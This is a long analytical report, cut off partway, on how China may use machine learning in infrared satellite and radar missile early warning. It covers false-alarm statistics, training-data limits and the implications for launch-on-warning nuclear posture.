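# Chinese writing on AI for strategic missile early warning and early-warning counterstrike

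## China's retaliatory strategy and how missile warning works

Strategic early warning means detecting, identifying and tracking a missile attack on the homeland early enough for national leaders to act. The United States and Russia have run such systems since the Cold War, using satellites that detect the heat of a launch and large radars that track the warheads. China is now building its own system, and Chinese military engineers publish papers on machine learning that it might use. This software learns from examples to tell a missile's exhaust from solar glare, or a warhead from a decoy.

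It is less clear why China wants early warning. Warning could help China move its weapons out of danger or intercept incoming missiles. It could also let China fire its own nuclear missiles before the incoming ones land, which would break with how China has planned for nuclear war since its first nuclear test in 1964.

### The traditional plan

Since 1964 China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy called no first use. Mao Zedong saw the bomb as protection against "nuclear blackmail" and had little interest in using it to fight wars, as Cheng (2025) recounts in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a paper for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mao and later leaders held that a "lean and effective" arsenal was enough. If an arsenal is meant only to deter a nuclear attack, the attacker just has to believe that a few missiles will survive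 and be fired in retaliation.

China is believed to store its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime and to raise the alert level only in a crisis. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper on China's options for a credible deterrent, China's leaders might wait days or weeks to retaliate even after a nuclear strike. They could use that time to establish who had attacked and on what scale, and then choose a response. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security estimates that separate storage alone would delay retaliation by hours or possibly days. Under such a plan, retaliation does not depend on warning, and a false alarm would do limited harm because leaders would wait for actual explosions before responding.

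Much of this still seems to hold. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China has about 620 warheads and think that nearly all of them are stored away from their launchers. Cheng, however, cites a 2024 estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that about 24 warheads were already on missiles. In an April 2026 report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Beijing says that its forces keep "a moderate level of alert" in normal times. According to the report, the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, would raise the alert under a nuclear threat, and a counterstrike would follow if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". That wording leaves open whether a country suffers an attack when the enemy's missiles take off or when they arrive.

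Some Chinese planners came to doubt that enough of the force would survive to carry out the plan, partly because some missiles are in silos. Silos cannot move, so an attacker can plot their coordinates years ahead, and a missile still in its silo during an attack may be destroyed. China has kept some missiles in silos for decades, and Kristensen and colleagues count about 350 new silos.

Many Chinese experts also fear that US precision conventional missiles, especially hypersonic ones, could destroy China's nuclear forces or their command posts without the United States crossing the nuclear threshold. It is not obvious how China should respond to such an attack under its no-first-use policy. US interceptors that could not stop a full Chinese salvo might also stop the few missiles that survived. The Arms Control Association reports that in a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government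 accused the United States of "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense" and listed strategic early warning among the capabilities China is improving.

Analysts disagree about how far these worries justify launching early. The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that China has a growing number of mobile missiles and missile submarines, so it should be increasingly confident that its forces can survive a first strike. On that view, launching early adds little deterrence and a good deal of risk. Kristensen and colleagues similarly argue that at least some of China's missiles would survive any attack because their launchers are hidden in tunnels across vast mountain areas. The silos complicate the argument, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because they do not know how many hold armed missiles.

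### From exhaust heat to a launch order

The most detailed public account of a warning chain is American. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) goes through a 111-page instruction that US Strategic Command issued in 2011. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request. The organisation it describes is specific to the US and may be out of date, but the physics of missile warning is the same for every country.

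A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, and an infrared warning satellite detects the hot exhaust against the Earth or the sky behind it. Other things look hot too. The American instruction lists the aurora, solar glare and interference as sources of confusion, and Hayes adds that the sensors pick up jet afterburners. If two satellites observe the same plume from different angles, operators can fix its position in three dimensions. A machine-learning classifier trained on labelled examples could use the brightness and movement of each hot spot over successive images to score how closely it resembles a launch.

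When a missile's engines stop, most of its heat signal disappears and the warhead coasts through space. A large phased-array radar, a fixed ground radar that steers its beam electronically, can detect the warhead thousands of kilometres away once it rises above the horizon. A computer then uses a series of position measurements to calculate its path and likely point of impact. Other objects may travel with the warhead, such as the spent rocket stage and decoys meant to confuse defences. A trained model could sort these objects by how they reflect the beam, or refine the predicted path.

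Data fusion turns measurements or judgments from several sensors into one estimate. In the simplest case, a computer checks whether a launch reported by a satellite and a track reported by a radar belong to the same missile. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers often go further, using machine learning to merge a target's features from many sensors into a single classification. This is hard to reconcile with an American safeguard called dual phenomenology, under which two sensors that work on different physical principles must each report an attack before anyone treats it as real.

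During **assessment**, officers and their computers judge whether this is an attack, who launched it, how big it is and where it is heading. They can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack, and reducing one error makes the other more likely. If the software scores every event and reports those above a threshold, lowering the threshold catches more real launches but also more glare. According to the American instruction, this relationship is adjustable, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

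US commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles fired at troops in the field, because this warning serves mainly to protect forces in the missile's path. For a strategic attack on the homeland, they demand unambiguous warning. A better model can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but someone still has to choose the threshold for issuing a warning.

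**Decision.** *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study the US Congress requested, divides a nuclear decision into assessing the situation, developing and comparing courses of action, and directing the force. In the worst case all of this has to happen within minutes, so a longer assessment leaves less time for deliberation. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can always decline to launch and keep gathering information. They also recommend better tools for presenting critical information to the president in a crisis, and such software is the obvious way for machine learning to enter the decision. Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, includes decision support and early warning among the parts of nuclear command where the People's Liberation Army may use AI. Such software would matter even without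 any authority to launch, because a leader with five minutes has little to go on except the summary it displays.

In China, the Central Military Commission gives the order to launch. Kristensen and colleagues describe six alert stages: day-to-day readiness, three grades of preparation, a preparatory order with precise timing and instructions for the launch units, and the formal order to fire. Machine learning could help match missiles to targets or schedule the launches.

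An intercontinental missile arrives in roughly half an hour, which is too little time to fire on warning if crews still have to fetch the warheads. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, name three requirements for firing on warning: systems that detect and track the attack, nuclear forces on alert, and a command structure that can process the warning and send out orders quickly enough. They judge that China has all three in rudimentary form but does not appear to have changed its posture yet. Better sensors and software can improve detection and help process warnings faster, but they do not put nuclear forces on alert.

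### Names for launching before impact

Launch under attack means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an incoming attack, before the warheads land. According to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2019), the United States wants this option so that it can respond before an attack destroys most of its nuclear forces, their command system and even the president. The essay also describes two dangers of the time pressure, which are that a president might fail to answer a real attack or might respond to a false alarm.

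Early-warning counterstrike (预警反击) is the Chinese term for launching a nuclear counterattack before enemy warheads explode. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book from the Academy of Military Science, gives the fullest description in Chinese doctrine. It says China could rapidly launch such a counterattack if conditions allow, if it is necessary, and if China has truly established that the enemy has launched nuclear missiles against it. The last condition is hard to meet because neither infrared satellites nor radar can detect what is inside a warhead.

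The same authors thought launch on warning was consistent with China's no-first-use pledge, since the enemy would have launched first. But Fu Cong, a former head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, has said it would violate the pledge.

Official US usage distinguishes "launch on warning" from "launch under attack", but many writers in English do not. Launch on warning usually suggests acting on a warning alone, whereas launch under attack suggests waiting until several independent sensors indicate that an attack is under way. Cheng notes that the US posture is technically launch under attack, then calls it launch on warning for simplicity. The Carnegie Endowment paper on China treats the two as one posture. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* quotes a State Department statement that the United States has no launch-on-warning doctrine, then remarks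 that people use the two terms interchangeably.

Historical sources also use these terms inconsistently. In declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2019), the White House adviser William Odom criticises "launch-under-attack", while a directive of President Reagan's provides for "launch-on-warning" as a way to keep Moscow uncertain. Some Russian experts take launch under attack to mean a reply after nuclear explosions have confirmed the strike. The Pentagon equates early-warning counterstrike with launch on warning, but that label does not establish how much confirmation China would require. It is more useful to compare these postures by whether a country launches before the incoming warheads land and what evidence it requires first.

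### Who writes the Chinese papers

Much of the published work on sensors comes from the Air Force Early Warning Academy, a military college. Richter and Tom cite two typical papers by Li Wenjie and colleagues. A 2019 paper analyses the objects in space that can trigger false alarms in infrared warning satellites, and a 2020 paper reviews techniques for suppressing those alarms.

Researchers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering, which belongs to the service that operates China's land-based missiles, model early-warning counterstrike as a whole operation. Cheng relies on four of their papers, published between 2016 and 2020, as evidence of growing interest. Chen Guiming's name is on all four, so they look more like the work of one research group than four separate endorsements. That makes them somewhat weaker evidence of what the Rocket Force at large thinks.

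Other authors may work closer to real equipment. Richter and Tom trace a paper on the design of a missile-recognition system to military units 63618 and 63615, which a researcher at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute has linked to the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang. A design from a test site is more suggestive than one from a classroom, but it doesn't show that the system was built.

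Civilian scholars and retired officers write mostly about strategy. Song Minghang, a master's student at East China Normal University, worked through a scenario in which China strikes the United States first and found that missile defences would stop all but a few missiles. Song concluded that China should keep its no-first-use policy. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel now at the Center for International Security and Strategy, has warned that false alarms become more likely as the major powers raise the readiness of their nuclear forces.

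A reader can learn from a technical paper which problems its authors think are worth solving, which methods they tried, and how well those methods worked on the authors' own data. In this field the data have to be largely simulated, because test launches provide real recordings but there is no recording of a mass nuclear attack to train on. A high accuracy figure therefore measures performance against the attack the authors imagined.

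The papers do not show whether anyone installed the method in a working system, what orders the operators have, or what evidence the leadership would demand before a launch. Richter and Tom suspect that China lacks a strict two-sensor rule, but they say this is difficult to assess with high confidence. Cheng reports that Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, doubts that expert discussion has much influence on decisions under Xi Jinping. Cheng also cites Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who points out that military texts neither dictate nor directly reflect the leaders' views. However, China restricts public discussion of nuclear matters, so if a view is published, the leadership may at least tolerate it.

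A paper's silence about launch rules is even weaker evidence. Engineers writing for an infrared technology journal would have no reason to set out such rules and probably wouldn't be allowed to. Even in the United States, the 2011 instruction became public only through a freedom of information request, seven years after Strategic Command issued it and with passages blacked out, and no comparable Chinese document is public.

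## Detecting a launch from space with infrared sensors

Foreign analysts believe that China's launch-detection satellites are part of the Tongxin Jishu Shiyan (TJS, "communication technology test") series. China officially describes recent TJS satellites as serving satellite communications, radio and television, data transmission and related technical tests. That may be true of some satellites in the series, but it is almost certainly not true of all of them. China has published no results from any of them, so outsiders have to infer each satellite's purpose from its orbit and behaviour.

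### Which satellites, and how many

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), released on 23 December 2025, is the main public source. It states that China probably added two satellites with likely infrared sensors in 2024 and early 2025. Kristensen and colleagues, citing the Pentagon, put the likely total at five as of early 2025. The Pentagon report also treats TJS and "Huoyan-1" as names for the same thing. ROOM (2023), a space magazine, translates Huoyan as "Fire Eyes", which would suit an infrared sensor.

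The Department's shorthand is too broad, since the TJS series includes satellites with quite different jobs. TJS-3 has repeatedly approached other countries' satellites, and the Department itself discusses it as a possible anti-satellite system. Independent trackers also disagree about which satellites watch for missiles. The table compares ROOM's assessments with those of Orbital Focus, a website that logs launches and orbits.

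| Satellite | Launched | Last position listed | Role according to Orbital Focus | Role according to ROOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TJS-1 | September 2015 | 154.7° E | possibly missile warning | electronic intelligence |
| TJS-2 | January 2017 | 66.5° E | possibly signals intelligence | missile warning |
| TJS-5 | January 2020 | 107.5° E | signals intelligence or missile warning | missile warning |
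| TJS-6 | February 2021 | 178.6° E | possibly missile warning | missile warning |
| TJS-7 | August 2021 | 99.5° W | possibly missile warning | uncertain |
| TJS-12 | December 2024 | 146.5° E | official description only | launched later |
| TJS-14 | January 2025 | 18.3° E | official description only | launched later |

ROOM's three warning satellites plus the Department's two would make five. The Department's two may well be TJS-12 and TJS-14, whose launch dates fit. TJS-2, TJS-5, TJS-6 and TJS-7 all arrived in orbits tilted by 1.0 degree to the equator, and TJS-12 and TJS-14 in orbits tilted by about 2 degrees. TJS-1, TJS-4 and TJS-9, which ROOM assigns to electronic intelligence, arrived with tilts below 0.2 degrees. This pattern is weak evidence for ROOM's sorting and for counting TJS-7 as a sixth warning satellite, because satellites with the same tilt may simply share a design.

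All seven satellites in the table are in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays near the same longitude. From there it can see roughly two-fifths of the Earth's surface at once, but not the poles. A warning satellite has to see the place a missile is launched from, and the United States keeps its land-based intercontinental missiles in silo fields centred on Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. From TJS-6's position over the Pacific, these fields are close to the horizon or just beyond it. In November 2022, TJS-7 moved to 99.5° west, the longitude of the central United States. If TJS-7 carries an infrared sensor, the move gave China a far better view of the American silos. The new position would also be excellent for listening to American radio signals, so the satellite's purpose remains uncertain.

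TJS-13, launched in December 2024, has a different kind of orbit, which ranges in altitude from about 1,700 to nearly 39,000 kilometres and is tilted 63 degrees to the equator. This lets the satellite spend long periods over the far north. The Soviet Union used such orbits for missile warning, but they are equally useful for high-latitude communications, which is closer to China's stated purpose for TJS-13. The satellite can't be one of the Department's two additions, because the Department says those are in geosynchronous orbit.

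The total may already be out of date. Orbital Radar, a launch database, lists the launches of TJS-24 on 26 May 2026 and TJS-25 on 11 June 2026 but doesn't give the satellites' roles. The trackers' estimates may also not be independent, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *China launches military satellite toward geostationary orbit* (Clark 2021) described TJS-6 as a suspected early-warning satellite when it was launched, and several later publications make the same identification. Kristensen and colleagues warn that reports on Chinese nuclear forces can build on each other's estimates without readers noticing.

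### The reported timing

The Department says that China's infrared satellites can "reportedly" detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. It does not say who reported these times or whether they come from a test, a design requirement or a Chinese publication.

The times are physically plausible. Cloud may hide a rocket in its first seconds, and even in clear weather the lower atmosphere absorbs much of the infrared light from its exhaust. The rocket may take half a minute or more to reach thinner, drier air. A sensor that takes a picture every 10 seconds would then have several chances to detect it within the 90 seconds. If detection takes the full 90 seconds, another 90 to 150 seconds remain for checking the signal, sending the data to the ground and having someone assess it before the alert goes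 out.

Four minutes into a half-hour flight, about 26 minutes remain. By then the engines of a solid-fuel missile, which burn for around three minutes, have usually stopped, and the satellite has collected most of the data it will get. Most of the time that software could save is therefore in the 90 to 150 seconds after detection. Even a perfect, instant classifier would give the leadership perhaps two more minutes. That is significant when the whole decision may take ten minutes, but faster image processing can't change the basic timetable.

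The figures apply to ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat, as Richter and Tom point out, and a satellite built to find rocket plumes may not detect them.

### From a bright spot to a launch report

The hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust emit strongly at certain infrared wavelengths, especially around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. The same gases in the lower atmosphere are cooler and absorb light at those wavelengths. A sensor tuned to these wavelengths therefore sees the ground and low clouds as fairly dark, and a missile stands out once it has risen above most of the absorbing air. High clouds cause more trouble because they sit above much of the water vapour and can reflect sunlight straight to the satellite.

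At this distance a missile is too small for its shape to be visible. If a sensor with 1,000 by 1,000 pixels views the whole disc of the Earth, each pixel covers an area about 13 kilometres across at the centre of the disc, far more than the width of a plume soon after launch. The missile then slightly brightens only one or two pixels, and the software has to find it from brightness and movement alone. Real sensors may scan the Earth in strips or stare at smaller regions, and the specifications of China's sensors are secret.

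The software first estimates how bright each pixel would be without a launch, which it can do from the same pixel in earlier frames, neighbouring pixels in the same frame, or both. It subtracts this estimate from the measured brightness, leaving a remainder that should be close to zero almost everywhere. It then divides the remainder by the standard deviation at that spot, which measures how much the brightness normally varies. A remainder of 50 units could easily be normal variation over shifting cloud, where the brightness often jumps by 40, but probably isn't over calm ocean, where it rarely changes by 5.

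The software next flags any pixel whose signal exceeds a threshold. If the random variation follows a bell curve, an empty pixel will exceed a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations about once in a million tests. A higher threshold produces fewer false detections but misses more faint missiles. The software then checks that the bright spot appears in several frames in a row, either in the same place or in a place a missile could have reached. If it does, a program or an operator uses the spot's whole history, including how it brightened, whether it dimmed when a rocket stage burned out, and its speed and direction, to classify it as a missile, a space launch, an aircraft or glare.

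### Why one frame is not enough

Persistence is needed because the sensor makes so many tests. Suppose the invented sensor reads its one million pixels every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day. That makes 8.64 billion tests a day. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the sensor produces an average of one false alarm per frame, or 8,640 a day, which is too many for any command centre to use it.

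The system can instead require the same pixel to cross the threshold in three frames in a row before it raises an alarm. If the errors are independent, so that a crossing in one frame makes a crossing in the next no more likely, the chance of three false crossings in a row is one in a million cubed, or one in a million million million. At 8.64 billion tests a day, that is one false alarm in about 317,000 years.

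But a missile may have left its first pixel by the next frame. If the software also accepts a crossing in any of the eight neighbouring pixels, there are nine places to look in the second frame and nine more in the third, which gives 81 possible paths. The interval between false alarms then falls to about 3,900 years, which is still more than good enough. A fast missile can cross several pixels in 10 seconds, and searching a wider area would produce more chance matches. Predicting where the target will go narrows the search. Richter and Tom cite a 2021 paper by Liu Hongliang, Chen Chao and Yue Kai, who combine several scans but search only inside a "prediction gate", the small area where a target's earlier track suggests it will appear next. Their method is for early-warning and surveillance systems generally, not infrared satellites specifically.

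Requiring three consecutive frames adds only 20 seconds, but it also makes a faint missile easier to miss. Suppose a missile's brightness averages 6 standard deviations above the background, with the usual random variation around that. It has about an 89% chance of crossing a threshold of 4.75 in any one frame, but only about a 70% chance of crossing it in all three. However, because the persistence rule removes noise, engineers can lower the threshold. At 4 standard deviations, the number of single-frame crossings rises to about 274,000 a day, but three in a row in the same pixel would happen by chance only about once in ten years. The missile's chance of passing all three tests rises to 93%. Designers can therefore use the rule to find fainter missiles as well as to suppress false alarms, and have to decide how much of each they want. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 technical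 texts on artificial intelligence by Chinese writers who, unlike US military analysts, were mainly concerned with missed detections. An engineer with that priority would lean towards the lower threshold.

This arithmetic assumes that threshold crossings in successive frames are independent, but many sources of false alarms last longer than the 10 seconds between frames. Sunlight glinting off a high cloud can stay in the same pixel for many minutes, and a damaged pixel can stay bright permanently. Suppose that one in a thousand of the original 8,640 daily crossings comes from a lasting glint, and that each such glint has a 90% chance of crossing the threshold again in each following frame. About seven false alarms a day would then pass the three-frame test, rather than the one in 317,000 years calculated above. Requiring ten frames in a row would still leave about three a day, and would take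 a minute and a half.

In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites falsely reported several American missile launches after sunlight reflected from high clouds into their sensors. The signal persisted, so waiting for another frame from the same satellite did not help identify the false alarm.

### Chinese work on false alarms

Persistent errors are hard to remove by counting frames, so engineers have to know what causes them. *Radiation characteristics analysis of space false alarm sources for infrared early warning satellite* (2019), by Li, Song and colleagues at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, describes the infrared radiation of objects in space that can set off an alarm. According to Richter and Tom, the aim was to provide a basis for technology that could identify what had triggered an alarm. An object in space can shine in the infrared by reflecting sunlight or by giving off its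 own heat, and the brightness of the two varies differently with wavelength. If engineers know how bright each kind of source is at each wavelength, they can choose the wavelengths where it looks least like a plume.

A year later, Li, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite System*, reviewed the causes of false alarms in these satellites and proposed several technical ways to suppress them. They argue that the problem "seriously affects the operational effectiveness of the overall system", which is evidence that at least some Chinese military engineers take false alarms seriously. However, four of the six authors also worked on the 2019 paper, so the two papers reflect one group's research, not a wider consensus. They also describe the satellites as part of an "anti-missile" warning system, which suggests that they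 were thinking at least partly of missile defence. A false alarm there might waste an interceptor, which would be far less serious than contributing to a mistaken nuclear launch.

The physical differences between a missile and each source of false alarms suggest how to filter that source out. An aurora usually spreads over many pixels, whereas a missile fills one or two, so a size test can separate them. An aircraft using its afterburner is small and hot, but it stays low and doesn't keep accelerating like a rocket. A satellite or piece of debris reflecting sunlight follows an orbit that a computer can look up in a catalogue. A high-energy particle striking the detector normally leaves a flash in just one frame, so the persistence rule removes it. Moving the sensor's aim slightly will expose a damaged pixel, because the Earth's image shifts while the pixel stays fixed on the detector.

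Glare is the hardest source to remove. Software can calculate where glare is likely from the positions of the sun, the satellite and the Earth, then raise the threshold in that area or ignore it for a while. But a missile that rises through the area is then more likely to go unseen. Comparing two wavelengths avoids this blind spot, because reflected sunlight and hot exhaust have different mixtures of infrared light, although a very bright glint may saturate both channels. A second satellite at a different angle is better still, since a glint that dazzles one satellite will usually miss the other. China's warning satellites appear to be spaced widely enough for this in some regions and not in others. (Radar provides a check of a different kind, discussed with the methods for combining the two.)

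### Where neural networks come in

A neural network is a program whose internal settings are adjusted by training on examples until its outputs match the right answers. It could replace almost any step between the raw image and the launch report, such as predicting the background, marking suspicious pixels or classifying a bright spot after several frames.

Much of the relevant Chinese research is about finding small, faint objects in infrared images of any kind. A 2024 survey, *单帧红外弱小目标检测技术研究现状与展望* ("Research Status and Prospect of Single Frame Infrared Dim Small Target Detection Technology"), gives a good overview of the field. It is a general survey that mentions space-based early warning as one application, alongside guiding munitions in the last part of their flight. It does not study nuclear warning, but the difficulties it describes are very close to those of a warning satellite: targets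 fill few pixels, their signal is weak, and backgrounds are full of edges, noise and rapid changes.

The survey compares four families of methods. Methods in the oldest family filter the image. One well-known filter, the top-hat transformation, erases every bright feature smaller than a chosen size, then subtracts the result from the original so that only the small bright features remain. It is quick, but it keeps any small bright speck, including a glint or the broken edge of a cloud. Another Chinese survey, *单帧红外图像多尺度小目标检测技术综述* ("A survey of multi-scale small target detection in single-frame infrared images"), cites a 2010 paper by Bai and Zhou on a version of this filter.

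The second family of methods measures contrast by comparing a small patch of the image with the patches around it. The reasoning is that a missile is brighter than its surroundings in every direction, while the edge of a cloud is brighter than its surroundings on only one side.

The third family treats detection as an optimisation problem. A typical version assumes that the image D is the sum of a background B and a target T. The background is repetitive, so a few patterns can describe most of it (such a matrix is called low-rank). The target is sparse, meaning that nearly all of its pixels are zero. The program looks for the B and T that best fit these descriptions and add up to D. This works well with regular backgrounds, but a lone glint is also sparse and tends to end up in T.

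The fourth family is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A deep network learns from labelled images what separates a target from clutter, whereas in the first three families an engineer decides this in advance. A common design has two halves. The first analyses the image at coarser and coarser scales to recognise surroundings such as a bank of cloud. The second works back up to the original size and scores each pixel on how likely it is to belong to a target.

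This design can lose small targets. Each step to a coarser scale typically halves the image's width and height, so a target two pixels wide shrinks to one pixel after one step and then blends into its neighbours. Networks built for this task therefore carry fine detail from the early layers directly to the later ones. Training is also difficult because almost every pixel is background. In a 256 by 256 pixel image with a four-pixel target, a network that labelled everything as background would be right for 99.99% of pixels but would never detect a missile. Designers compensate by giving errors on target pixels much more weight.

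For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor measure. Researchers generally report how many targets the network found and what fraction of empty pixels it wrongly marked. If a network wrongly marks one empty pixel in a million, it produces about one false pixel in every 15 test images of 256 by 256 pixels. On the million-pixel sensor from the example above, the same rate produces one false pixel in every frame, or 8,640 a day. A network with very good published results can therefore still need all the later stages of checking.

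The survey prefers single-frame methods, arguing that they are simpler, respond faster and are easier to build into hardware, while multi-frame methods need more data and take longer. This argument is more persuasive for a munition with a second or two left before impact than for a warning satellite. An alert time of three or four minutes leaves room for the 20 seconds needed to collect two more frames, and the example shows how much noise those frames remove. A network for launch warning would probably do best with the whole sequence, because a missile's brightening and acceleration most clearly distinguish it from a lasting glint.

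Glints are also the strongest case for using machine learning here. A fixed rule can count frames, but a network could in principle learn how thousands of glints form, drift and fade, and use that to score new ones. Richter and Tom report that several Chinese analysts expect artificial intelligence in warning sensors to improve the data, help tell real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. These gains are technically plausible, but no results from the TJS satellites have been published, so there is no public measure of how well any network performs on their images and no public evidence that one is in use.

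### Too few launches to learn from

Training and testing such a network requires images with and without missiles, and those without are far easier to get. The hypothetical sensor would collect 8,640 frames a day, and over time these would cover every season, sun angle and type of weather. China could record years of real glints and clouds with its own satellites and train a network to ignore them.

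Real launches are much rarer. Orbital Radar's database contains 7,332 orbital launch attempts since 1957, but TJS satellites could have observed only those since 2015, and space launches are an imperfect substitute for an attack. Many space rockets burn liquid fuel and climb more slowly than a solid-fuel missile. They also leave from a few known sites, often at announced times. A network trained mostly on these launches could learn to associate launches with spaceports and give a low score to a plume over Montana or the open Pacific.

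Missile tests are closer to a real attack. The Department describes China firing a DF-31B missile about 11,000 kilometres from Hainan into the Pacific in September 2024, and launching several intercontinental missiles in quick succession into western China that December. China knows the exact time and path of its own tests, so they are ideal for checking satellite data, but they involve only Chinese missiles with Chinese engines. The United States test-fires Minuteman missiles from California and Trident missiles from submarines, often off Florida, and a sensor at TJS-7's position would have a good view of both coasts. However, the American tests would add only a handful of examples a year, nearly all of them single missiles or small groups.

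Engineers make up for the shortage of real launch data with simulation. They calculate how bright a plume would be at each altitude and viewing angle, blur it as the sensor's optics would, add noise and insert it into a background image. They can produce a million launches this way, from any place and in any weather. But a network may learn patterns that exist only in the simulation. If the simulated plumes are slightly too smooth, or always brighten at the same rate, the network may rely on that and miss a real missile whose plume looks different. Testing it on more images from the same simulator will not reveal the problem, because those images have the same flaw. A better test is to train the network only on simulated launches and save all the real ones for the final check, though there are so few that the result will be imprecise.

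A developer can measure a system's false-alarm rate on real observations, but this takes years. If the system runs for a year without a false alarm, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about three a year. After ten years without one, the limit is still about one every three years. The chance of missing a real attack is harder to estimate because the evidence comes largely from the simulator.

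## Tracking warheads by radar and predicting their path

Once a missile's engines stop, an infrared satellite has little left to track, and ground-based radar is the next sensor to detect the attack. Erickson (2025), summarising the US Department of Defense's latest report, writes that China's large phased-array radars can "probably" detect ballistic missiles at high altitude from thousands of kilometres away. The radars would corroborate the satellites' warning and might allow a counterstrike before the warheads explode. A radar can also calculate where each warhead will land, which a satellite can estimate only roughly.

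### The reported sites

A large phased-array radar is as big as a building and hard to hide, so commercial satellite images show where it is and often which way it faces. According to Defense News' *New Chinese radar looks towards Japan, satellite image shows* (2022), China has two arrays on a mountaintop in Yiyuan County, Shandong. The first, finished in 2013 or 2014, faces south-southeast, almost certainly to cover Taiwan. China built the second after November 2019, and it faces northeast. A source told the South China Morning Post that this second array had been monitoring missile threats from the two Koreas and Japan for some time.

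The evidence for some other sites is weaker. DefenseMirror's *China Developing Long-Range Early Warning System* relies partly on photographs posted by internet users, and The Tribune's *China's new radar can detect missile tests in Bay of Bengal* cites unnamed Indian sources. GBP's *A new long range early warning Chinese radar revealed* reprints the Defense News story, so it adds no independent evidence.

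| Site | Reported coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yiyuan, Shandong | Taiwan; the Koreas, most of Japan, part of Russia's Far East | Defense News |
| Lin'an, Zhejiang, and a site in Heilongjiang | between them, Japan, Korea and Taiwan | GBP |
| Korla, Xinjiang | India | GBP |
| Xinjiang, town not named | Siberia | DefenseMirror |
| Yunnan, near Myanmar | Bay of Bengal, Indian Ocean | The Tribune |
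| Fujian | Alaska and Japan | DefenseMirror |

Some lists add Pingliang, in the inland province of Gansu. The Pentagon writes only of "several" radars, while The Tribune counts at least seven. The counts may differ partly because some sources count arrays and others count sites. The same radar can also appear under several names. EurAsian Times reports that an analyst placed one station at Jiamusi, in Heilongjiang, and dated it to before 2011, with an upgrade in 2021. Other lists name Huanan, which is a county within Jiamusi. The Tribune mentions radars in "Korla and Xinjiang", although Korla is in Xinjiang. It also puts India's missile test island 2,000 to 2,200 km from the Yunnan radar, but Yunnan's entire border with Myanmar is within about 1,500 km of the island. The report of a new radar in Yunnan may still be right, but its details need caution.

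The radars now belong to the Aerospace Force. On 19 April 2024 China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had run its military space activities, and reorganised its parts into three arms. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Military Aerospace Force*, the Aerospace Force has seven main space bases, whose missions include missile warning. The Tribune places the Yunnan radar under one of them, Base 37. The Diplomat (2025) describes state video of an Aerospace Force warning station with a phased-array radar working in the P band, at wavelengths of roughly 30 centimetres to a metre. The Air Force, whose academy writes many of the tracking papers, therefore does not run these radars, and the Aerospace Force would have to adopt the academy's methods before they could be used there.

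Most of these reports describe the radars as monitoring China's neighbours, but some of the arrays could also detect an American attack. A missile fired from Montana at Beijing would arrive from the north-northeast. A similar American array can steer its beam 60 degrees to either side, and if the newer Yiyuan array can do the same, the missile's path would be well inside its coverage.

Western China is harder to cover. A missile aimed at the silo field near Hami, in Xinjiang, would come in over Siberia. Hami is about 2,900 km from Jiamusi, so the curve of the Earth would hide the last 730 km of the warhead's descent from a radar at Jiamusi. It therefore matters a good deal whether a radar in Xinjiang faces India or Siberia. The reports of each direction could both be true if there is more than one array.

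### About ten minutes of warning

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a distant warhead stays hidden until it rises above the horizon. At that moment the line from the radar to the warhead just grazes the ground and makes a right angle with the Earth's radius at the radar. If R is the Earth's radius, h the warhead's height and d its distance from the radar, Pythagoras gives:

(R + h)² = R² + d², so d = √(2Rh + h²)

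With R = 6,371 km and h = 1,000 km, d is about 3,700 km. A warhead on an intercontinental path speeds up as it falls, from a little under 6 km a second at 1,000 km up to about 7 km a second. At an average of 6.2 km a second, it covers the 3,700 km in about ten minutes.

The exact warning time depends on the missile's path and the radar's location. A missile fired from Montana at Beijing on the most fuel-efficient path would peak at an altitude of about 1,300 km and come into view of a radar at Beijing nearly 12 minutes before impact. A radar in Heilongjiang, some 1,300 km closer to the attacker, would give Beijing nearly five minutes more. A missile fired from a submarine in the western Pacific would leave less time because its flight is shorter.

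More powerful radars would not help much, because the horizon already limits how far away they can track warheads. DefenseMirror gives the Heilongjiang radar a range of 5,500 km, and The Tribune gives the Yunnan radar more than 5,000 km. A target 5,000 km away is above the horizon only if it is at least 1,700 km up, which is higher than most intercontinental warheads climb. The extra range is more useful for tracking satellites.

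The horizon also delays radar warning until well after satellite warning. If the satellites' reported timing is right, an alert reaches a command centre three to four minutes after launch. A radar in Heilongjiang would first detect a warhead from Montana about 15 minutes after launch, and a radar at Beijing would detect it after about 20. The command centre would therefore have to wait more than ten minutes to check the satellite alert against data from either radar.

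### From echoes to an impact point

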